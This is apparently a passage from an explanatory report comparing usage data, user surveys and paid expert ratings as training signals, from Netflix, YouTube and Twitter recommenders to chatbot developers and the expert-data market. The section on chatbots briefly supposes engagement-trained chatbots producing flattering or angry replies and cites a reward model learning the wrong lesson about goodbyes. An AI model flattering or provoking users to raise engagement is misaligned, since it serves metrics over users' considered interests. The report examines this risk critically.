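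The tests sometimes contradicted people's judgement. Netflix compared two lists of titles similar to the political drama *House of Cards*. People often think the list with the original version of the series is better, but the one with more popular titles did better in the test. Members also ask for as much choice as possible, but Gomez-Uribe and Hunt find that a few compelling options work better. These results favour learning from behaviour, at least if the aim is to get people to watch and stay subscribed.

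Choosing a measure of success was still difficult. Cancellation rates change so little that Netflix would need about 2 million people in each test group to detect a difference of 0.1 percentage points, assuming half the members stayed. It therefore relied heavily on viewing time, which tends to rise with retention. But counting hours gives too much credit to long series, and counting different titles probably gives too much to films. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt call the right balance an open problem.

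Netflix kept asking for ratings, but in April 2017 it replaced the stars with a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down. Netflix's *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs* explains that many members had misunderstood the stars, because on shopping and review sites a rating contributes to a public average. Members gave three times as many ratings with thumbs. In April 2022 Netflix added a double thumbs-up, and its *Double the Thumbs For Even Better Recommendations* presents this as a way to separate what members love from what they only like. Viewing records don't show that difference well, because someone who finishes a film may have loved it or just had nothing better to do.

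### What a play can show

Some recommenders never had ratings to learn from. *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* (Hu, Koren and Volinsky, 2008) describes a system, built at the telecoms company AT&T, that recommended television programmes. It could not ask viewers anything and had only records of how much of each programme a household's set had played. These records do not show dislikes, because a viewer who missed a programme may never have heard of it. A programme may also have played while the viewer was asleep. More viewing does not mean more liking either, because people may watch their favourite film once but a series they only quite like every week.

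Their solution was to turn each record into a guess about whether the viewer likes the programme and a level of confidence in that guess. The guess is 1 if the viewer has watched any of it and 0 otherwise. The confidence is

c = 1 + 40r

where r is the number of times the viewer has watched the whole programme. A programme that someone has never watched gets a confidence of 1, one watched 70 per cent of the way through gets 29, and one watched twice gets 81. The system then describes each viewer and each programme with a short list of numbers, which it combines to predict the guesses. It adjusts these numbers to reduce its squared errors, weighted by confidence, so a mistake about the programme watched twice counts 81 times as much as an equal mistake about the unwatched one.

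Hu and colleagues report that the method compared well with carefully tuned versions of other methods. *Implicit data and collaborative filtering* (2013) describes how Spotify also worked from behaviour, using a table of how often each user had played each track. But giving more confidence to repeated behaviour corrects only for one-off accidents. If someone falls asleep in front of the same channel every night, the system will assign high confidence to a preference for its late programmes.

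### YouTube's clicks, watch time and surveys

In 2008, YouTube recommended whatever had the most views. Its later, personalised system treated a click as a sign that the viewer would find the video satisfying. *On YouTube's recommendation system* gives the example of a tennis fan looking for Wimbledon highlights who keeps clicking on videos that turn out to show someone talking about the match in a bedroom. The system counted each click as a success, although the fan had not found the highlights.

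YouTube added watch time to its signals in 2012. Views immediately fell by 20 per cent, but the company accepted the loss because it thought watch time better reflected what viewers valued. But people also stay up late watching random videos and regret it, so YouTube began asking some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars and explain a high or low rating. It counts time as "valued watchtime" only if the viewer gives the video four or five stars.

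Few people answer these surveys, so YouTube trains a model to predict how everyone else would have answered and checks its predictions against answers held out of the training data. This is much the same as training a reward model on comparisons that people are paid to make. By answering the surveys, ordinary users explicitly curate what the system learns from, and their answers correct a far larger record of behaviour.

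YouTube also has goals besides viewers' satisfaction. Someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, but the company does not want to recommend it. For news and information, trained evaluators judge videos and channels using published guidelines, and doctors help with medical content. YouTube trains models on these judgements and uses the models across the whole site, where their output can override clicks, watch time and survey answers. The goals do not always conflict. When YouTube demoted salacious and tabloid-style videos, watch time rose by 0.5 per cent over two and a half months.

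Outsiders can't easily check how much weight the surveys carry, because YouTube describes a system with no set formula. Fortune (2019) quotes a spokeswoman saying that the company changed its recommender in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", which it measured with surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. But Fortune's unnamed sources described two new company metrics, "quality watch time" and total time on the site. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, argues that YouTube still puts engagement ahead of people's well-being. YouTube's account is good evidence that the company found behaviour insufficient, but weaker evidence that surveys solved the problem.

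### When more engagement means less value

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model people whose impulses conflict with their considered preferences. They introduce the model with the example of a party guest who eats a whole bowl of crisps and still hopes that the host won't refill it. They assume that the platform only wants to make its users happy, so the trouble in their model comes from treating what people do as what they want, rather than from greed.

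In the model, a person watches one item after another. Each item is worth v until the person has had enough, and nothing after that. At every step the person also gives up W, the value of doing something else. After each item, the chance that the person still wants more is q. There is also a chance p that impulse carries them on to the next item whether they want it or not. On average, a visit then lasts for

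items watched = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

and its net value to the person is

value = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

The first part of each formula covers the items the person wants, and the second part covers those they watch on impulse after they have had enough. If v is 1.5 and W is 1, each wanted item brings a net gain of 0.5.

| Type of content | q | p | Items watched | Value of the visit |
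|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pull on impulse | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Some pull | 0.9 | 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| Strong pull | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| Holds real interest for longer | 0.93 | 0 | 14 | 7 |

The visits in the last two rows look the same in a log of visit lengths, although one is worth seven times as much as the other. Above a pull of about 0.83, a visit leaves the person worse off, and someone who foresees this stays away altogether. Just below that point, visits last for 15 items and are worth nothing. A platform that increased the pull to lengthen visits would therefore see them get steadily longer until its users suddenly left.

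The model also shows a gap in the argument that Netflix's members would cancel if the service were not valuable. In the model, people decide whether to visit by their considered preferences, so their returning is better evidence of value than the length of their visits. But returning shows only that a visit is worth more than nothing. Users facing the strong pull would keep coming back for a value of 1 when they could have had 5.

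Engagement can mislead even when people aren't acting on impulse. A set of instructional videos may hold people longer because it takes longer to explain what they came to learn. If each item were worth 3 and people were satisfied after 5 items, the visit would be worth 10, twice as much as the visit in the first row of the table, and would take half the time. A platform that preferred longer visits would choose the worse videos.

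Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys to find out which kind of content a platform has. The platform could ask users how long they want to stay and compare their answers with how long they do stay. With the strong pull, people want 10 items and watch 14. A small survey could reveal that gap, and the platform would then know how far to trust its much larger record of behaviour. Reducing unwanted time to zero would be a poor goal, though, because a platform that nobody visits would also meet it.

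Kleinberg and colleagues did not fit the model to data from a real platform, and they assumed that people correctly foresee what a visit will be worth. They also chose to treat considered preferences as the real ones. That is a value judgement, which most people would probably accept in the case of the crisps.

### The audit of Twitter's ranking

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether users' behaviour on Twitter (now X) differed from what they said they wanted. At the time, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting whether a user would retweet, reply to, linger on or otherwise engage with them. Users could switch to a timeline that showed the latest tweets from accounts they followed.

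In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users through an online marketplace for small tasks. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants read all of these tweets in random order. For each one, they said which emotions it expressed, which emotions it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. They also answered further questions about political tweets.

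The table shows how the tweets Twitter's ranking chose differed from the latest tweets, in standard deviations, a measure of how much scores usually vary. A difference of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is moderate.

| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Partisanship | not asked | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | not asked | +0.24 |
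| Reader's opinion of the other side | not asked | −0.17 |
| Whether the reader wants such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Twitter's own A/B tests had found that people spend more time on the site with this ranking, so their behaviour showed a preference for it. When asked, however, users liked its choices only slightly more overall and liked its political choices less. These differences were small, so users did not hate the feed it gave them, but the comparison makes it less likely that the extra anger was simply what they wanted. Both timelines depended on whom people had chosen to follow, and participants judged each tweet separately.

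Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline for each person from the same twenty or so tweets, choosing the ten that the person said they most wanted. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than Twitter's ranking did. But the partisanship fell almost entirely because tweets from the other political side disappeared. Hostility towards the reader's own side also fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Choosing tweets this way could therefore have left people hearing mostly from those who agreed with them.

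This drawback may be smaller in practice. The researchers could choose from only about twenty tweets, half of them selected for engagement, while a platform could find more civil tweets from the other side. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of those less hostile to the other side, the timeline became much less hostile without showing people more from their own side. The aim of reducing hostility came from the researchers, not from users' behaviour or stated wishes.

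The audit studied Twitter at a single point in time, and its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. It also could not show lasting effects on opinion. Milli and colleagues cite a separate experiment on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of the ranking on hostility between political camps over periods of up to three months. But such experiments do not capture whether people learn to post whatever the ranking rewards.

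Surveys can reveal when a person's impulses conflict with their considered wishes, but they help less when one person's wishes conflict with other people's interests. A user who asks for fewer tweets from political opponents may still want that on reflection, and somebody else then has to decide whether the platform should grant the request.

### How far the precedent applies to chatbots

A feed ranks things that people have made. If Twitter's ranking favours anger, it can show an angry tweet to more people, but a person has to write it first. A chatbot trained on the same kind of signal writes the angry or flattering sentence itself, and can do so for every user as soon as the developer releases the new version. Feeds can also change what people make, but only slowly, as many authors change their habits. The same error in the reward could therefore do damage faster in a chatbot.

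Chatbot developers also have less evidence about each output. Millions of people may play the same film, and Hu and colleagues' method works because viewers' histories overlap. A chatbot's answer is usually written for one person and seen by nobody else. The developer therefore has to train a model to predict how people would react to new answers from their text, and that model can learn the wrong lesson, as Meta's did about saying goodbye. The success of recommenders without ratings is thus weaker evidence than it first appears that chatbots can learn from usage data.

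Chatbots have better data than recommender systems in another respect. Milli and colleagues note that platforms rarely observe stated preferences, which come from surveys or controls such as a "do not recommend" button. Chatbot users state their aims in nearly every conversation and often complain in words when an answer fails, so chat logs contain much of what a video site has to ask its users. Platforms could close part of this gap by letting people type what they want to see, but they would then have to decide what to show someone who asks for documentaries and watches comedies.

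Users tell a chatbot what answer they want now, but they seldom say whether they want it to contradict them or would rather spend less time with it. Long conversations are as ambiguous as long visits to a video site, because the user may have been interested, may have stayed on impulse, or may have needed six messages to get an answer that should have taken one. A developer could follow YouTube and ask a small random sample of users, some days later, whether a conversation had been worth their time, then train a model to predict everyone else's answers. That would not be enough for medical questions, on which YouTube itself asks doctors.

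## What developers pay for and what practitioners expect

Chatbot developers pay doctors, lawyers, programmers and poets for their judgement, often through companies such as Surge and Mercor, which recruit the experts, organise the work and sell the results as training data. Most of the available figures show spending on this work rising quickly, which suggests that usage data is not replacing it. But the figures are patchy and do not prove that developers need what they buy.

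### What the money buys

At Surge, one group of experts may do the original work while another reviews it. Nick Heiner, who is responsible for the simulated settings where models practise tasks, told Fast Company that Surge may also check the reviewers and demote those who review badly.

Contra, a hiring platform with more than 1.7 million creative professionals, started Contra Labs in 2026 to connect them with AI developers who want opinions on their models' output. Its chief executive, Ben Huffman, says that people at the top of their fields can earn about $50 to $250 an hour. Lambert estimates that a preference from an AI judge costs less than a cent, so $50, the low end of that hourly range, would buy more than 5,000 of them.

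Taste Labs, a start-up that collects expert judgements of design, launched in June 2026 with a team of 20 and has raised $18.5 million, according to AI Engineer's *AI training data and design evaluation infrastructure*. It vets people for aesthetic judgement and has them nominate others. Hume's critics asked how to find good judges without already knowing what is good. This method is a practical answer, but it could also fill the group with people who like the same things.

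The company's founder, Thais Castello Branco, wants to use human judgement only where a program cannot check the result. In a talk summarised in AI Engineer's *Ending AI Slop* (2026), she gives the example of a web page that has to match a brand. The brand's designers have already chosen its colours, typefaces and spacing, so a program can check a new page against them. It is harder to check whether an unconventional layout works, and she thinks people still judge that better than AI models do.

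She also treats disagreements differently depending on their subject. If two designers disagree about whether a heading lines up with the text, one of them is probably wrong. If they disagree about style, both may be right, and a design halfway between their preferences might please neither. She therefore proposes recording each judge's tastes along with their verdicts, though she has not shown that models trained this way are better.

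Some companies get expert judgement without buying it from a supplier. Figma, which makes design software, collects examples of "great" and "good" work from its own designers. Usage data would not easily distinguish the two, since customers may keep both. Krea, which makes image generators, gives the architecture firm Henning Larsen a generator trained on architectural work in return for feedback. Estimates of spending on data may miss such arrangements.

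### How much developers spend

There are no reliable totals for what developers spend. *Feeding the machine*, a 2025 article, cites rough estimates from investors and industry insiders of over $10 billion for that year, most of it from about five companies.

Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, more than in all of 2025, according to a financial document reported by The Information and relayed in Chinese by 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*. About 91 per cent of that revenue came from developers of general-purpose AI models. In June, sales were running at $2 billion a year. By November, the company's chief executive, Brendan Foody, claimed a rate of $3 billion, according to NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each*. CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026) reports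 that investors had doubled their valuation of the company in about a year.

Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to its experts. If that share still holds, they earn over $160 million a month through Mercor alone.

But some of the money in this market pays for things other than human judgement. Micro1, a smaller competitor, increased its annualised sales from $100 million to $500 million in eight months, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by Inc. Russia. It increasingly sells data that software generates without human involvement, such as descriptions of videos. Mercor has bought Deeptune, which builds reinforcement learning environments. These are simulated software in which a model can learn by completing tasks, and some researchers expect them to replace human feedback in certain cases.

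At least one large buyer, OpenAI, expected to spend less on training data. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* gives a forecast of $500 million for 2026 and describes the cost as falling. If about five companies account for most of a $10 billion market, they spend up to $2 billion each on average. OpenAI may spend much less than the others, or the two figures may cover different things.

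Developers also pay for usage data. According to *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), suppliers in China can charge 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for one record of a user's behaviour, and about 10,000 yuan for a full record of someone carrying out a work task. In the article, a friend at the developer DeepSeek advises the founder of a profitable AI app to stop making products and sell data.

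These prices are far above Lambert's figure of about a dollar per human preference, although a record of a whole task contains much more than one comparison. A developer with a popular product collects these records as people use it, but other developers may have to buy them, so replacing experts with usage data might not save those developers money.

The same article reports that Chinese developers now calculate the return on the data they buy and run ablations, experiments that remove a dataset to see how much it contributed. Some have stopped using suppliers whose data turned out to be disorderly. Castello Branco acknowledges that Taste Labs does not always get precise enough feedback from leading developers to know what a particular contribution achieved.

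High spending therefore shows that developers think expert data is worth buying, or that they fear going without it while competitors buy it. It does not show that expert data was the only way to get the same result, and it is an even weaker guide to the future, because models can take over work that people do now, as happened with writing example answers.

### What practitioners expect

The people who know this market best also have a financial stake in it. Foody (2026) writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that AI is "only as useful as the human expertise behind it". The same post announces that investors had put $750 million into a company that sells human expertise. Companies with popular products have the opposite interest. If user behaviour provides better training data, Cursor's users give it an advantage that a competitor cannot get by hiring raters. These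 interests don't make either side's claims false, but a confident forecast from either is weak evidence without results to support it.

Edwin Chen, Surge's founder, told Fast Company that models with taste are inevitable "very soon". He says that models improve every few months at things people considered uniquely human, such as creativity. But he does not expect them to acquire taste just by becoming more intelligent, because he thinks people have to teach them what to care about. He expects models to learn taste from people like Surge's poets, which is different from learning it from usage data.

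Huffman denies that a model can have taste. He accepts that preference data improves a model's output, but says models will never create something new that resonates with people, because "they just don't have a pulse". He and Chen may disagree less about output than it seems. Ben Blumenrose, a designer and investor, can still tell AI-generated websites from professional ones, but expects this to become very hard within six months to a year. If Blumenrose is right, Huffman could still say that models lack taste, but a customer who only wanted a good website would have little reason to care.

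The critic and designer Celine Nguyen doubts that more data will produce the best creative work. In *Why We Like Things*, an essay published in the magazine Asterisk in August 2026, she infers from a copyright settlement that Anthropic's models have "read" at least 482,460 books. Yet she prefers the stories of Lydia Davis, who has almost certainly read fewer, to anything by Claude Opus 4.8, and she concludes that selectivity matters more than scale. One reader's preference for an exceptional writer cannot establish this, and programs can also be selective, as pretraining filters are.

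Her point that taste keeps shifting is a stronger objection. When a style becomes dominant, people usually turn against it. A usage log would record them turning away, but might contain no examples of what they would like next. Paid ratings of existing work have the same limitation. Blumenrose expects designers to respond to AI by making stranger and more personal websites, and Fast Company suggests that someone may then teach a model those choices too.

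Others think the human advantage is small or temporary. The literary scholar Leif Weatherby told Nguyen that language models already incorporate judgements of taste, from literary criticism to ratings of answers. In his view, the belief that taste is the last thing unique to humans comes from anxiety among industry leaders. *Taste Is Not a Moat* argues that taste gives people an advantage only over what AI can do by default, which keeps improving.

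Part of the disagreement is about what taste is. Evan Spiegel, the head of Snap, said in The New York Times' *Is taste the one thing AI can’t replace?* (2026) that taste in product design means anticipating what people want. By that definition, usage data is an obvious source for learning taste. Nguyen prefers an account that Hannah Arendt drew from Kant, in which someone who judges a thing beautiful imagines how others would respond and tries to win their agreement. A poet might try to persuade others through written comments, but a click involves no such attempt.

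In their 2025 essay *The Era of Experience*, the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton also argue that expert ratings limit what a system can learn when experts judge an output before seeing its results. An expert who rates a cake recipe before anyone has baked it may reject a recipe that would have worked, and a system trained on such ratings cannot discover what the expert fails to appreciate. Silver and Sutton would rather have systems learn from consequences, such as whether the person who ate the cake enjoyed it.

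This argument counts against experts' predictions but still leaves a role for people, because somebody has to eat the cake and report on it. It is most convincing when the expert could not have foreseen a later result. A poem's main result is its effect on readers, so a poet who reads it carefully is already experiencing one of those effects. Which readers' experience should count is still an open question.

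### Must people say what they want?

Heiner thinks people will stay involved even if Chen's forecast is right. If AI is built to serve humans, he told Fast Company, then "we do need to speak up" about what we want it to be. His argument can be set out like this:

1. AI systems exist to serve people.
2. To serve people, a system has to aim at what they want.
3. Developers cannot know what people want unless people tell them.
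4. People will therefore have to keep telling them.

Heiner's premise about service is conditional, and a company that builds a chatbot mainly to increase engagement may not meet the condition. Giving people what they want also doesn't always serve them, since they sometimes want flattery that harms them. A more plausible aim for a system is what people would want after reflection, but quick ratings and clicks don't reliably show that.

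The most disputed premise is that people have to tell developers what they want. A defender of usage data can reply that people do this whenever they use a product. A programmer who deletes a suggestion has rejected it, and a user who asks for a shorter answer has stated a preference directly. *Taste Is Not a Moat* gives the example of TikTok, which combines millions of swipes, skips and replays into something that works like taste, without needing any one user to have great taste. If this is enough, people can keep telling developers what they want without being hired to do so.

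However, people can use something without endorsing it. Fast Company reports that the look of Claude Design, Anthropic's design tool, is spreading across the internet. Suppose every affordable tool produced websites in that style. Small businesses would use them, and the logs would show millions of people keeping the designs, even if many of them would have chosen something else if they could. As in the choice model, keeping a design shows only how it compares with the available alternatives.

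This reply weakens the case for learning from clicks more than the case for learning from conversation, because messages aren't limited to a list of options. A user can write "I hate these gradients, give me a plain page" even if the product did not offer one.

Paid raters also choose under constraints. A poet asked to compare two poems may dislike both. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a communications expert whose client sharply cut the time for each task, after which she earned nothing for tasks that ran over. Her hurried judgments might not show what she thought on reflection. Asking people lets a developer offer alternatives missing from the product, allow enough time and invite reasons, but the developer has to choose to do so.

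Heiner's argument also does not show that the people who speak should be paid experts. He uses "we" to mean humanity, while Surge relies on people it selects, and Mercor, according to Bianet, claims to accept only 1 to 2 per cent of applicants. Experts may know more about what makes a poem good, but that does not give them the right to decide what everyone else's chatbot should be like. If the argument is about who has a right to be heard, ordinary users have at least as strong a claim. They could be heard through surveys, public consultation or control over their own settings, none of which requires a market in expert ratings.

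### Whose behaviour developers can use

Usage data is a poor way to give people a say if they do not know that developers are learning from it. A programmer who deletes a line may not know that the deletion could influence a future model. Consent therefore affects whether use expresses people's wishes, and it also limits how much data a developer can collect.

Companies' terms for training on usage data differ by type of customer. GitHub trains on Copilot users' behaviour unless they opt out. In August 2025, Anthropic asked users of its consumer plans to choose whether it could train on their chats. The change did not apply to its business services. OpenAI announced in 2023 that, unless customers agreed, it would not train on data sent through its programming interface, which businesses use to build products. Ordinary ChatGPT users had to switch training off.

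The people left in the training data may therefore differ from the product's users as a whole. Suppose 60 per cent of a coding assistant's use is under contracts that exclude it from training. Professionals on those contracts accept one kind of suggestion 20 per cent of the time, while people coding at home accept it 50 per cent of the time. The average across both groups is 32 per cent, but the developer logs only the 50 per cent from home users. Under the simplified reward for Cursor's autocomplete, which favours suggestions accepted more than a quarter of the time, training on this log would teach the model to show professionals a suggestion that they reject four times out of five.

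A larger log would not correct this bias, because it would contain more of the same people. Users who opt out could add to the bias if they are more cautious or do more sensitive work than those who keep the default setting. The developer could adjust for the difference if it knew how the missing users behaved, but to learn that it would need their permission or a separate study that some of them agreed to join.

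These limits may explain part of the demand for experts. Foody writes that developers want models to do economically valuable work, and that "the clearest picture of that work lives inside enterprises". A developer that lacks permission to train on what lawyers do in their firms' accounts can hire lawyers to perform and judge similar tasks. Because it is paying for expert judgement partly for lack of that permission, its spending does not show whether expert judgement or usage data would have taught the model more.

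More of this behaviour may also enter training if companies adapt openly available models to their own work. Foody says a growing number want to do so, and Mercor expects model developers to supply less than a third of its revenue by 2030. A law firm could train such a model on its own lawyers' edits without sharing them with a large developer. The model would then learn the firm's habits, including any mistakes its lawyers do not notice.
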